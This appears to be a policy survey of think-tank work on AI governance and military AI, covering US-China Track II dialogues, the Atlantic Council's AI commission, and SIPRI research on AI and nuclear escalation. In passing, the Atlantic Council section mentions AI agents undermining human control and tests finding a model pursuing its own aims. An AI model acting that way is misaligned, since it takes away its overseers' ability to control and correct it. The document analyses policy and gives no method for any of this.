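Beijing's words and conduct differ most clearly on open models. The 2025 framework treats them as a source of risk, yet in 2026 Zhipu published the full weights of GLM-5.3, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Beijing may have judged the model safe enough, or it may have valued the commercial and diplomatic benefits more. Either way, its policy toward its own companies is better evidence of its priorities than a statement in a journal.

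### Overlapping bodies instead of one agency

Carnegie's work on international institutions starts from the difficulty of getting governments to agree. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued that the world should plan for a set of overlapping institutions, which political scientists call a regime complex, rather than one central agency. Climate policy already works this way, with a UN treaty, a scientific panel, development banks and smaller clubs of countries.

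This approach fits AI because AI raises many separate problems. Diplomats who negotiate over autonomous weapons know little about technical standards for chatbots, and a dispute over one need not block progress on the other. Smaller groups can also act without waiting for every state. The main drawbacks are that governments can choose whichever body suits them and that no one is responsible for filling the gaps.

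Qing Yuan's essay makes this complaint about the present system, describing the UN, regional organizations, summits and industry alliances as working side by side with too little coordination. Its example is a flaw in a widely used open-source model that harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. Countries had different rules on when to report such flaws and how much to disclose, and the confusion delayed the response. A single agency could have set one rule, but only if the major powers had agreed to obey it. A narrower agreement on reporting flaws would have solved the same problem, and governments could reach one within a regime complex.

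In August 2024 Carnegie published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues, with researchers at Oxford. They proposed that the UN produce broad reports with close involvement from governments, while independent scientists continued to write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to shape, but their involvement takes time and can weaken the text. Independent scientists can keep up with the technology better but have less influence with ministers. Producing both reports would keep both advantages, but a government could quote whichever one it preferred.

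Much of this now exists. The independent report became the *International AI Safety Report*, to which Singer and another Carnegie researcher, Jane Munga, contributed. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Carnegie's influence on these steps is hard to establish because Britain had commissioned the independent report before Carnegie's paper appeared, and UN advisers were already discussing a panel.

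China has added its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in 2026. Qing Yuan presents it as an answer to the demands of developing countries. Washington and Beijing also agreed on 26 September 2026 to set up a formal AI dialogue, with a session planned for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The result resembles the regime complex Klein and Patrick had in mind, but its parts have different sponsors. China's new organization could become a forum where the two powers compare safety practices, or a rival body that writes its own standards.

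## Brookings and its unofficial US-China dialogue on military AI

Brookings spreads its AI work across several programs, whereas CSIS has a single AI center. In the Foreign Policy program, scholars at the John L. Thornton China Center and the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology study AI in war and diplomacy. Governance Studies, the program on American government and regulation, deals more with rules for technology companies. The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative brings together scholars from different programs. Its former director, Chris Meserole, helped start Brookings' talks with Chinese experts and now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety.

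Brookings takes no institutional position, so its scholars can publish without agreeing on a common line, and their proposals on China contradict each other. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan proposed in 2026 that the United States and China agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, so that terrorists could not simply turn to whichever country had the laxer ones. Michael O'Hanlon, replying in the same publication, doubted that such steps would be enough while the major powers deployed advanced technology against each other, and suggested that China and Taiwan find a formula for coexistence. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted official talks to stay a modest exchange of technical practices. Nobody has to reconcile these proposals, so an official can find a Brookings paper to support quite different policies.

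### Who takes part

The dialogue with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) grew out of a fear that the two countries would misread each other. In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar with members of both teams, Meserole recalled that around 2018 people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race while their governments barely communicated. Systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, had convinced many of them that AI was improving very fast. Meserole and his colleagues also drew on nuclear history, in which the two superpowers worked out norms first and other countries adopted them later. According to Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, Brookings proposed the talks after a forum at Tsinghua in July 2019, and the first round took place in October.

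The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the talks and helped organize them. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of Berggruen, called for "a partnership of rivals" in his essay *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, wants AI to make wars safer for civilians.

Most participants are academics or former officials. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, took over the American team that John Allen had led. Its members have included David Edelman of MIT and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution. Xiao's team draws on more than 20 experts, not all of whom attend each round. One of them, Lu Chuanying, works at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

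### Memos, games and definitions

Both teams kept the discussions confidential for the first 15 months. Before the early rounds, they exchanged memos on how they understood particular topics, and Meserole thinks the memos on how AI fails mattered most. If American officers believe that China's engineers do not understand these failures, they will expect China to rush unsafe weapons into service and may feel pressure to rush their own. A Chinese memo describing the same failures weakens this reasoning, but only slightly, because a scholar's memo is poor evidence of what the Chinese military knows or would do.

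Schneider added scenarios, at first simple written ones and later games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. In one scenario, an AI-enabled mistake during a conventional war threatens to cause escalation that neither side wants. She wrote the scenarios so that players could not tell which country was which. The first set included AI and nuclear weapons, and she found participants willing to discuss them. The teams also took turns proposing scenarios, and the differences between their choices showed what each side feared most.

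The first three rounds covered off-limits targets and data. Fu and Allen reported that the teams asked whether there should be "AI-free zones", and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data in ways that make a weapon mistake civilians for soldiers. The two leaders published shared principles, such as human oversight and respect for international law, but no list of forbidden targets. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, which would let diplomats write a rule for each level. However, a single grade could obscure who controls the most important function, since a drone might fly itself entirely but leave the decision to fire to a person.

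The teams' most concrete product is a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". According to Brookings, they compared definitions that their governments' agencies had already published, rather than trying to agree on one for each term. Suppose one country calls a weapon autonomous only if nobody can stop it after launch, and the other uses the word for any weapon that picks its own targets. They could sign a ban on autonomous weapons and still disagree about which weapons it covers. Comparing definitions would reveal the problem before they signed. Xiao was encouraged that the five main nuclear powers had published a joint glossary in 2022 after ten years of work.

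At the webinar, Ryan Hass, who directs the Thornton China Center, said the Chinese participants were more skeptical than the Americans about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Lu did not think current methods would lead to it, though Xiao said Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely on the point. Schneider thought it was more useful to ask when leaders would believe AI was good enough to make strategic decisions for them, because they might then delegate those decisions even if they were wrong about AI's abilities.

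### One proposal in two versions

In late 2025 members of both teams published a set of essays, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Melanie Sisson's opening essay described a crisis as beginning with either a technical failure or a government's decision to use AI dangerously, after which each military response creates another chance for AI to fail. Since governments cannot regulate every possible cause, Sisson offered three ways to set priorities: by probability multiplied by seriousness, by the number of scenarios anyone can foresee, or by how soon a technology will be ready. She admitted that there is no accepted method for estimating the probabilities and no reason to trust one approach more than another.

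Kahl responded with eight measures to explore, including notice of exercises with drone swarms, ways to verify that a message from the other government is not a deepfake, and a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. He also proposed human control over weapons in peacetime encounters. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, also addressed human control but set different boundaries for it.

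| | Kahl | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rule applies | Peacetime encounters between the two militaries, such as air intercepts and ships shadowing each other | Nuclear command and control, and identifying targets in lethal operations |
| What a person must do | Authorize any use of a weapon | Either approve the action or supervise the system and be able to step in |
| What AI may do alone | Not specified | Over time, some surveillance and logistics |
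| What counts as control | Affirmative authorization | Control that is demonstrable and gives the person a real chance to intervene |

In a hypothetical case, a patrol plane flies toward the other country's destroyer. The ship's AI system classifies the approach as an attack and gives the officer on duty 20 seconds to respond. If the officer hesitates, the ship does not fire under Kahl's rule, which requires human authorization, but the system could fire under the looser of Sun's two arrangements unless someone stops it. Kahl's rule protects the crew if the plane is harmless, but the ship could be lost if the attack is real. The congressional AI commission argued that people react too slowly to AI-directed missiles, so a navy would probably want an exception for missile defense. That exception would be safe only if the system could reliably tell a missile from a plane.

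Sun's version addresses a weakness in Kahl's. An officer who has two seconds to decide and approves every alert is giving affirmative authorization but has no real control. Sun warned that the human role is often reduced to such formal approval. The two versions could be combined by requiring a person to give approval and the ship to record what that person saw and how long they had to decide.

Neither navy would readily show such records to the other, and Kahl warned that inspections close enough to check military AI might expose secrets. Participants in what appears to be a separate Track II dialogue played out a case in which an algorithm killed the other country's pilot against its operators' intentions, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). They concluded that neither government would believe it was an accident unless the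 two had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. A pledge like Kahl's would therefore be much more useful for changing how each navy sets up its own ships than for explaining a death afterward.

Xiao's essay put more weight on trust. Xiao saw the two countries as caught in a security dilemma, in which each one's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and recommended "red lines", meaning subjects too sensitive for cooperation. Sun used the same phrase for military uses of AI that both countries would forbid. Two scholars at the same center thus used a key term differently in one publication, which suggests that the glossary needs more work.

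### The Biden-Xi statement

Participants' largest claim for the dialogue concerns a statement Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before. He added that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI.

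The agreement, as both governments reported it, covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems that inform it. The White House also reported that both leaders had stressed developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but China's foreign ministry left that out of its account, as Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* shows. Zheng Lefeng, a member of the Chinese team, called the agreement "largely symbolic", though he thought it proved that the two rivals could still agree on unacceptable risks.

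At the webinar, Kahl said with pride that the presidents had endorsed a principle the two teams already shared. Forrest went further and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary," but the dates do not support his claim. The teams published their shared view on nuclear weapons in April 2024 and the glossary in August. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that the joint statement took more than a year to negotiate, so official work on it had begun by November 2023, before either publication.

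Private discussions could still have helped, since the teams had worked through nuclear scenarios and Kahl had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon. But Sullivan's account of the obstacles suggests they played a limited role. He wrote that Beijing generally distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing would set China apart from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. A better glossary would not have removed either obstacle. The principle was also not new, since the congressional commission had urged Washington in 2021 to seek the same commitment from China. The public record shows at most that Chinese experts openly accepted the idea some months before Xi did, which may have made it easier for him to agree.

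Claims about earlier steps are similarly hard to test. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings talks with helping to prepare the official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A former senior US official, who took part in Track II dialogues and so had a stake in the answer, told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the 2023 Biden-Xi summit without them. There are also many such dialogues. Concordia AI counts 12 between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. In one, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts spent nearly two years on practices for testing military AI, published in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024).

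### Doubts about the talks

Skeptics worry about what the other side learns from the talks, and IAPS warns that this could include how to build more dangerous systems. The memos on failure carry a similar risk, because a description of how a weapon fails can also help an enemy defeat it. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for Beijing, and welcomed it because the American message would arrive faster through Chinese intelligence. This is a good answer for general arguments about safety that Americans want China to hear, but it does not address the risk of a careless remark about a particular weapon.

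The exchange may also be uneven. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable public statements from China. A skeptic could conclude that China learns about American thinking in detail and shares little of its own. Even if China were willing to make a promise, it would be hard to hold China to it. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street, points out that AI has no equivalent of the naval tonnage that negotiators once counted.

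Skeptics' best evidence is the record of the official talks. After more than four years of the Brookings dialogue, the governments met in Geneva with different expectations of the agenda, and Hass, on Brookings' podcast, called the meeting "shambolic". Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another official round. Hass blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which scholars do not control. Still, if the dialogue deserves credit for helping bring about the meeting, its failure to align expectations counts against the claim that it had laid the groundwork for official talks.

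Participants defend the talks in fairly modest terms. Edelman said they rest on mutual interest, not trust. Xiao acknowledged that political tension had limited progress and that new sanctions made the meetings harder. Hass has found that some rounds that seem to achieve nothing are followed by a sudden advance. Many negotiations probably go this way, but the pattern makes it hard for a funder to tell a slow year from a failing project.

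## The Atlantic Council and its commission on AI

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that promotes American leadership alongside allies, organized its main AI project, the Commission on Artificial Intelligence, around technology companies. The commission began work in October 2025 and on 1 June 2026 published a plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI.

### How AI came to the Council's technology programs

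The Atlantic Council runs five technology programs, according to its publication *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, has investigated online disinformation since 2016, using posts, images and other public evidence. AI affects this work by making fake pictures and videos cheap to produce. The lab also studies how authoritarian governments spread their digital systems abroad. The AI commission cited the lab's February 2026 study of the Digital Silk Road, through which China builds digital infrastructure in other countries.

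The GeoTech Center, which ran the commission, covers technology and data more broadly. In spring 2025 the Atlantic Council published pieces in its *GeoTech Cues* series on geothermal power, Indian opinion on climate change and "sovereign AI", meaning governments' efforts to control their own AI. An earlier GeoTech Commission, from 2021 to 2023, dealt with technology leadership, supply chains and global health. Its work on AI was partly about how to train workers.

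The second commission dealt only with AI. In the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, the Council's president, Frederick Kempe, presented the commission as a response to a race. He wrote that if the United States and its allies lost, AI could serve autocratic control more than democratic empowerment.

### Who sat on the commission

Two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress were honorary co-chairs: Senators Todd Young and John Hickenlooper and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Suzan DelBene. The working co-chairs were Ron Ash, chief executive of Accenture Federal Services, which sells technology services to US agencies, and Kemba Walden of the Paladin Global Institute, who sits on the Council's board.

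The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the commission's final report, lists 19 other commissioners, 13 of whom worked for technology suppliers. Seven of the 13 came from companies that sell AI models, AI chips or cloud computing: Amazon Web Services, AMD, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Three came from Atlassian, Salesforce and Snowflake, which sell cloud software with AI built in, and three from Arista, Cisco and Siemens, which supply data centers with networking or electrical equipment. The remaining six commissioners were three people from the Council, a consultant, a lawyer and the head of the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation.

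In a column for the Atlantic Council, Kempe wrote that the commissioners' companies made up roughly a quarter of US stock market value, or nearly $18 trillion. He also described the members as leaders from government, academia and industry, but the Council listed none of them with a university post, and the only serving officials were the four honorary co-chairs.

### Six domains and seven findings

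The commission divided its work into six domains and made several recommendations in each.

| Domain | A problem it identified | A remedy it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Federal spending on AI research has stayed near $3.3 billion a year for four years | Double non-defense spending every year until it reaches $32 billion |
| Talent | A $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas deters skilled workers | A new visa for AI experts |
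| Governance | States are passing different AI laws, and Congress has passed no general one | Federal standards on risk, transparency and incident reporting |
| Supply chain | A handful of companies make the most advanced chips | Longer-lasting incentives to make and package chips at home |
| Energy | The United States added 55 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and China added 543 | Faster permits and a larger grid |
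| Allies and partners | Other countries fear depending on American systems | An "allied AI stack" that combines American and partners' technology |

The $32 billion target comes from the congressional AI commission.

Seven findings cut across the domains:

1. The United States cannot compete unless its public trusts AI.
2. Spreading AI through the economy matters as much as inventing better models.
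3. New models have changed global security, and the country must respond urgently.
4. Policymakers should manage AI as one system, since a weakness in one part holds back the rest.
5. Allies multiply American strength.
6. A strategy has to outlast a single administration or budget cycle.
7. The government needs a consistent way to measure progress.

The second finding sets the commission apart from SCSP, which had urged Trump to start several large AGI programs. The commissioners thought Americans paid too much attention to the race for AGI and too little to ordinary use of AI. They set American adoption rates of 38% in the information sector, 13% in manufacturing and 8% in transportation against China's goal of 70% across its economy by 2027. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the American figures describe current use and the Chinese figure is a target.

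Kempe thought the first finding was the most striking. In one survey, only 38% of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with 79% to 84% of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. The commissioners accepted that Americans had real reasons to worry, including jobs, children and electricity bills. But they were mainly concerned that distrust would slow the country down, so their remedies include publicity as well as protection. For instance, they called concern about water "largely overhyped" and proposed campaigns comparing data centers with farms and golf courses. They calculated that the water used to produce one hamburger would supply about 71,000 ChatGPT searches. That comparison doesn't help a dry town where a large data center can use up to 5 million gallons a day, though it may reassure someone who feels guilty about using a chatbot.

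### A national AI scorecard

The commission's main practical proposal is a national scorecard covering public trust and all six domains. The commissioners argued that the government already has plenty of data, but agencies and researchers collect it separately, using different definitions and timescales. They also wanted policymakers to distinguish leading indicators, which give early signs of trouble, from lagging ones such as productivity, which change only after the effects have set in.

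The "interconnection queue" consists mostly of power projects waiting to connect to the grid. Delay in the queue is a leading indicator of electricity shortages. If the wait grows this year, data centers may run short of electricity several years from now, which leaves time to build transmission lines.

Another indicator is how long federal agencies take to buy and deploy AI. The commissioners regarded speed as one of the clearest signs that a government can manage the technology. But an agency could speed up by testing less, so the measure would be misleading without a record of failures.

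Public trust is the hardest indicator to interpret. The commissioners wanted to measure confidence in both AI systems and the institutions that use them, and they called trust a measurable indicator of "system integrity". Surveys can't measure system integrity, because confidence may rise when systems become safer or when companies advertise them well, and it may fall when journalists expose a flaw that existed all along.

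In May 2026, GAO, the audit agency of Congress, published its own framework for assessing AI competitiveness. Its analysts choose the outcomes they care about before they select indicators. This order helps when indicators conflict. For example, slow adoption in manufacturing matters more than a lead in frontier models if the goal is more productive factories, but the reverse may be true for military advantage.

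### Catastrophe, control and Mythos

The commission wrote little about AI that escapes human control. The word "catastrophic" appears three times in the running text of its report. The first is where the commissioners listed "catastrophic or uncontrolled forms of warfare" among the existential risks that worry Americans. The second describes what could happen if adversaries acquired game-changing cyber capabilities first. The third concerns data centers, where some cuts in electricity use "might not be catastrophic".

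"Superintelligence" appears once, in a reference to the race in Silicon Valley, and "loss of control" never appears. "Alignment" appears repeatedly, always to mean agreement between policies, institutions or countries. The commissioners came closest to the technical meaning when they said that governments need the capacity to "adopt, oversee, and align AI systems", which they did not explain.

The commissioners touched on the subject in other words. In the chapter on allies, they warned that AI agents make highly automated decisions that "risk undermining human control" more than earlier models did. They proposed international standards and sharing information about risks. A passage headed "Risks of frontier models and AGI" discusses weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the bodies that test models, but not AGI itself. The commissioners recommended public money for better evaluations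 and argued that serious safety failures could set "the industry back by years". They did not discuss what a government should do if a test found that a model was pursuing its own aims.

They treated cybersecurity as the most urgent danger, largely because of Anthropic's Mythos model. In an April 2026 column for the Atlantic Council, Kempe wrote that Mythos could find and exploit thousands of unknown flaws in software that banks, communications and utilities depend on. Anthropic was restricting access to the model. Kempe considered Mythos a more important geopolitical warning than the war around Iran, and reported that central bankers visiting the Council raised it in private as often as slow growth or debt.

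The commissioners concluded that the United States must keep its lead, because a lead gives it time to repair vulnerable systems before an adversary has similar tools. They wanted Congress to fund the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalog of known software flaws, and to strengthen the federal cybersecurity agency. They also proposed a center where companies and officials could share warnings about AI, and a successor to the board that investigated major cyber incidents until the government dissolved it.

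These repairs would be useful whichever country leads in AI. The argument for the lead is weaker, because extra time helps only if someone uses it, and the commissioners themselves say the government had been weakening the institutions that would do the work. The lead may also be short, given the hacking ability of the open Chinese model GLM-5.3, and it would not protect against a criminal who misuses an American model.

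The commission's remit probably explains its silence on loss of control better than the companies' involvement does. The Council had asked it to study American competitiveness in six areas, and safety was not one of them. Anthropic, which had a seat, warns about such risks publicly. The commission also mentioned biological weapons only in passing. The Council hosts a separate commission on biodefense and lists its November 2026 report, which covers how to trace biological attacks "from anthrax to AI".

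In *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), Atlantic Council experts assessed new commitments by AI company leaders and the risk to the human race. A week later, in September 2026, the Council's GeoTech Center published *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), on the limits of current testing.

### What companies know and what they want

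Companies can tell a commission things that officials and scholars may not know. The commissioners pointed out, for example, that chip policy concentrates on the most advanced AI chips and neglects field-programmable gate arrays, which users can reconfigure after manufacture. Defense and telecommunications systems need these chips, which are made on older types of production lines where China has built enormous capacity. AMD, a leading maker of these chips, could benefit from the incentives that the commission proposed for them. The report doesn't record who suggested what, so it's unclear whether AMD's member raised the point.

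The members' jobs also suggest that the companies were offering political as much as technical knowledge. According to the Atlantic Council's list at the launch (2025), six of the 13 members from technology suppliers worked in public policy, government affairs or external affairs. Two more worked on business with the public sector.

The other argument for industry commissions is that their members may be good at getting recommendations adopted. Companies can carry out some proposals themselves, such as sharing warnings about cyberattacks or giving researchers access to expensive robots. The honorary co-chairs can put others into bills. Young and Hickenlooper spoke at the launch of the report, as did Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, according to the program for the Atlantic Council's *How the US and allies can win the AI era* (2026). Their attendance shows that the commission had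 access to people in power, but not that they will act on the report.

The risk is capture, in which the companies a policy should restrain end up shaping it. Export controls are a good test because the members' interests conflicted. NVIDIA and AMD sell AI chips and gain from a larger market, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy them in vast numbers. The commissioners wanted controls that did not undermine American companies' "commercial viability", which chip sellers would welcome. But in the energy chapter they argued that selling advanced chips to adversaries could raise prices at home, leaving the big cloud companies with less money for data centers and power. That argues against the sales NVIDIA wants, so the report does not simply follow the interests of the commission's chipmakers, though it does give weight to the costs of other companies on the commission.

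Some recommendations would cost the industry money or limit its freedom. The commissioners wanted data centers to pay the full cost of infrastructure built only for them, and they wanted some federal standards to be mandatory. They also warned that a badly designed federal law could override state rules that protect civil rights and public safety. These passages are evidence against complete capture by the industry. But the commissioners did not propose letting any agency block or delay the release of a dangerous model, a power that all the AI developers represented on the commission would have had reason to resist. Much of what they did propose, including faster government purchasing, tax credits for adoption and more visas, would help nearly every company represented.

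The Atlantic Council's formal defense against such pressure is its *Intellectual Independence Policy*. Under the policy, the Council takes no positions, publications represent their authors' views, and donors must accept that the Council controls the content and conclusions of work they pay for. The Council puts this condition in writing for every gift of $250 or more. During a dispute over one donor's money, Kempe told Politico that the Council takes no funding without that condition.

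The policy gives staff a good reason to refuse if a donor demands a change. Council staff and contributors wrote the report, and the only commissioner among the named authors was Graham Brookie, who works for the Council. But a commissioner from a company can still influence the work through months of discussion about which problems matter. Formal independence does not always prevent pressure from donors either. In 2014 The New York Times reported that scholars at Washington research groups said they had felt pushed toward conclusions friendly to the foreign governments that funded them. Companies may behave differently from governments.

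Council authors have since taken positions that would please AI companies and others that would not. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), about an Anthropic product, warned that until Congress acts, developers could see flagship products suspended with little notice. In October, *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that a new voluntary industry accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Individual authors can evidently disagree with the companies.

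The commission's own report makes it harder to tell what each member supported. The co-chairs wrote of "consensus", but the Council says that the findings do not imply endorsement by every commissioner or their employers. A company can therefore take credit for a popular recommendation and disown an awkward one. The congressional commissioners at least voted on their text. A published vote that allowed dissent would have shown whether NVIDIA's member accepted the passage on chip sales. If independent safety researchers had held seats, someone would have been responsible for asking about loss of control.

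Without such a record, proposals that would disadvantage the members deserve more trust than those that would benefit them all. The same caution applies to SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, a December 2026 report on jobs by a task force that SCSP ran with NVIDIA.

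## British and European institutes working on AI and security

The Atlantic Council's commission hoped to combine American and partner technology in one "allied AI stack". British and European institutes advise governments that would have to decide whether to join. These countries build few frontier models of their own, so they depend on American and, to a lesser extent, Chinese technology. They make security policy through NATO and, in most cases, the European Union. Several have a long tradition of arms control, and public money funds much of their think tanks' research. Some of the institutes give different advice from their American counterparts, as their position would suggest, but others hold views close to Washington's.

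### RUSI and the British armed forces

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), which the Duke of Wellington founded in London in 1831, most resembles CNAS. RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security* describes the program's focus as securing a "strategic advantage" through AI at a time of geopolitical tension. Its researchers also assess British and international strategies for designing, managing and using AI.

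RUSI often works with the armed forces and their suppliers. It launched a paper on trust in military AI with the defense company QinetiQ, according to Shephard Media's *Armies need to build more trust in AI, experts say*. It also worked with the American Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) on *Human–Machine Teaming* (2024), a project that involved separate work with the British Ministry of Defence and a US Marine Corps laboratory. The partners looked for capabilities that could give Western militaries a competitive edge before 2030, SCSP's deadline for the contest with China.

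RUSI's *Trust in AI*, the QinetiQ paper, argues that armed forces will get little from AI if they add it to old command structures. Commanders would need to understand their machine "teammates" well enough to work with and challenge them. Officers can challenge a machine only if they have time, and RUSI's more recent work deals with that difficulty.

In April 2026 RUSI published a commentary on reports that American forces had struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The commentary, which Wired-Gov reposted as *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), says that misunderstandings about AI's part in the strikes had obscured the deeper question of how quickly modern militaries are trading deliberation for speed. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that average does not measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many officers work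 at once and may have chosen some targets weeks earlier. Answering RUSI's question would require records of individual decisions, which armed forces rarely release.

Noah Sylvia, a RUSI researcher, told The i Paper that some of the British forces' essential programs are decades old and do not connect to each other (RUSI, *How the UK will fight wars in the age of ‘killer robots’*, 2026). The ministry must modernize these systems before it can "add the AI on top", and has struggled to do so. If Sylvia is right, dependence on foreign AI is not yet the main thing holding the British military back.

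### The Turing Institute's security center

Dependence matters more at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research center at the Alan Turing Institute in London, because it is close to the British intelligence agencies. According to the UK government, the eavesdropping agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned a CETaS report on how AI can help analysts and the officials who rely on them.

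In April 2026, CETaS published a report on how Britain should prepare for the next phase of frontier AI. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, CETaS thought future breakthroughs were unlikely to come from larger models alone. It expected them to come from a mix of complementary techniques, hybrid systems and specialized models, and warned that Britain could fall behind if it focused only on model size.

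This conclusion is convenient for a country that cannot afford the largest models. A University of Surrey white paper calls competing with the United States and China nearly impossible, given their investment in capital, infrastructure and talent. CETaS could still be right about the technology, but American and Chinese developers can also adopt a better technique and run it on far more compute. A change of method would therefore help Britain only if the new methods needed much less hardware or British developers kept a lead in using them.

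CETaS has also worked on AI assurance, meaning independent checks that a system does what its maker claims. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) argued in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that good assurance would let organizations adopt AI quickly and could help the British economy grow. The congressional AI commission made a similar argument for testing. The paper also found that several factors limited both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them.

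Other CETaS research resembles American work on strategic competition. DIGIT's *How Worried Should We Be About Hostile State AI Collaboration?* describes one CETaS report, which examined AI cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a risk to British security.

### How AI could turn a conventional war nuclear

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has studied weapons and arms control since 1966. Researchers from its programs on AI governance and on weapons of mass destruction work together on AI and nuclear risk. While CNAS and others have examined AI in nuclear warning and targeting, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI (2025), focused on AI that armed forces use outside their nuclear systems. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches does not cover such uses, and only just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states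 have made that promise.

Their argument starts with *entanglement*, the sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear forces. The United States uses the same satellites to detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander system can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If a country uses AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite that serves both forces, it may want only an advantage in a conventional war, but its enemy may believe a nuclear strike is coming and respond accordingly. AI adds to this old danger if it makes such an attack seem more likely to work, and therefore more tempting.

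Chernavskikh and Palayer described two ways AI could escalate a crisis. One is through *decision-support systems*, which organize information for commanders, predict what will happen or recommend what to do. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws. An enemy's intentions are much harder to infer from its movements, yet a commander may see both predictions on the same screen and trust them equally. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, a habit known as *automation bias*. They may do so even when they understand the system, if they have too little time or too much data to check.

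*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that because there have been few nuclear crises, developers of such systems lack historical data to train them on and may have to rely on large language models. The paper also discusses missed attacks and false alarms. A government that fears overlooking a stealthy strike may adopt more automation, and if it makes its warning system more sensitive, it will get more false alarms.

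Both SIPRI papers mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and chose not to report it. Chernavskikh and Palayer doubted that current AI could question a warning as he did. His case shows that a person can correct a machine, but one famous success is little evidence of how often people would.

The other route is through autonomous conventional weapons that can find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. A government that expects to lose its missile launchers or submarines may decide to use them first. As evidence that nuclear powers take this seriously, the two researchers pointed to Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Ukraine had used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond to those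 strikes with nuclear weapons, so the examples are evidence that drones have changed Russia's stated policy, but not that drones bring nuclear war close.

Chernavskikh and Palayer thought the danger varied by country. They expected the large, varied arsenals of technologically advanced states to survive a first strike in the near term and worried more about India, Pakistan and North Korea. They also thought mistakes were less likely to escalate where governments keep warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, as China and India typically do. Su and colleagues give reasons to be less confident about that. They cite a retired Chinese officer who claimed that China could retaliate before enemy warheads landed. They also report that India has put Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews fit the warheads in advance.

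Su and colleagues take their best example from the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which they describe as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

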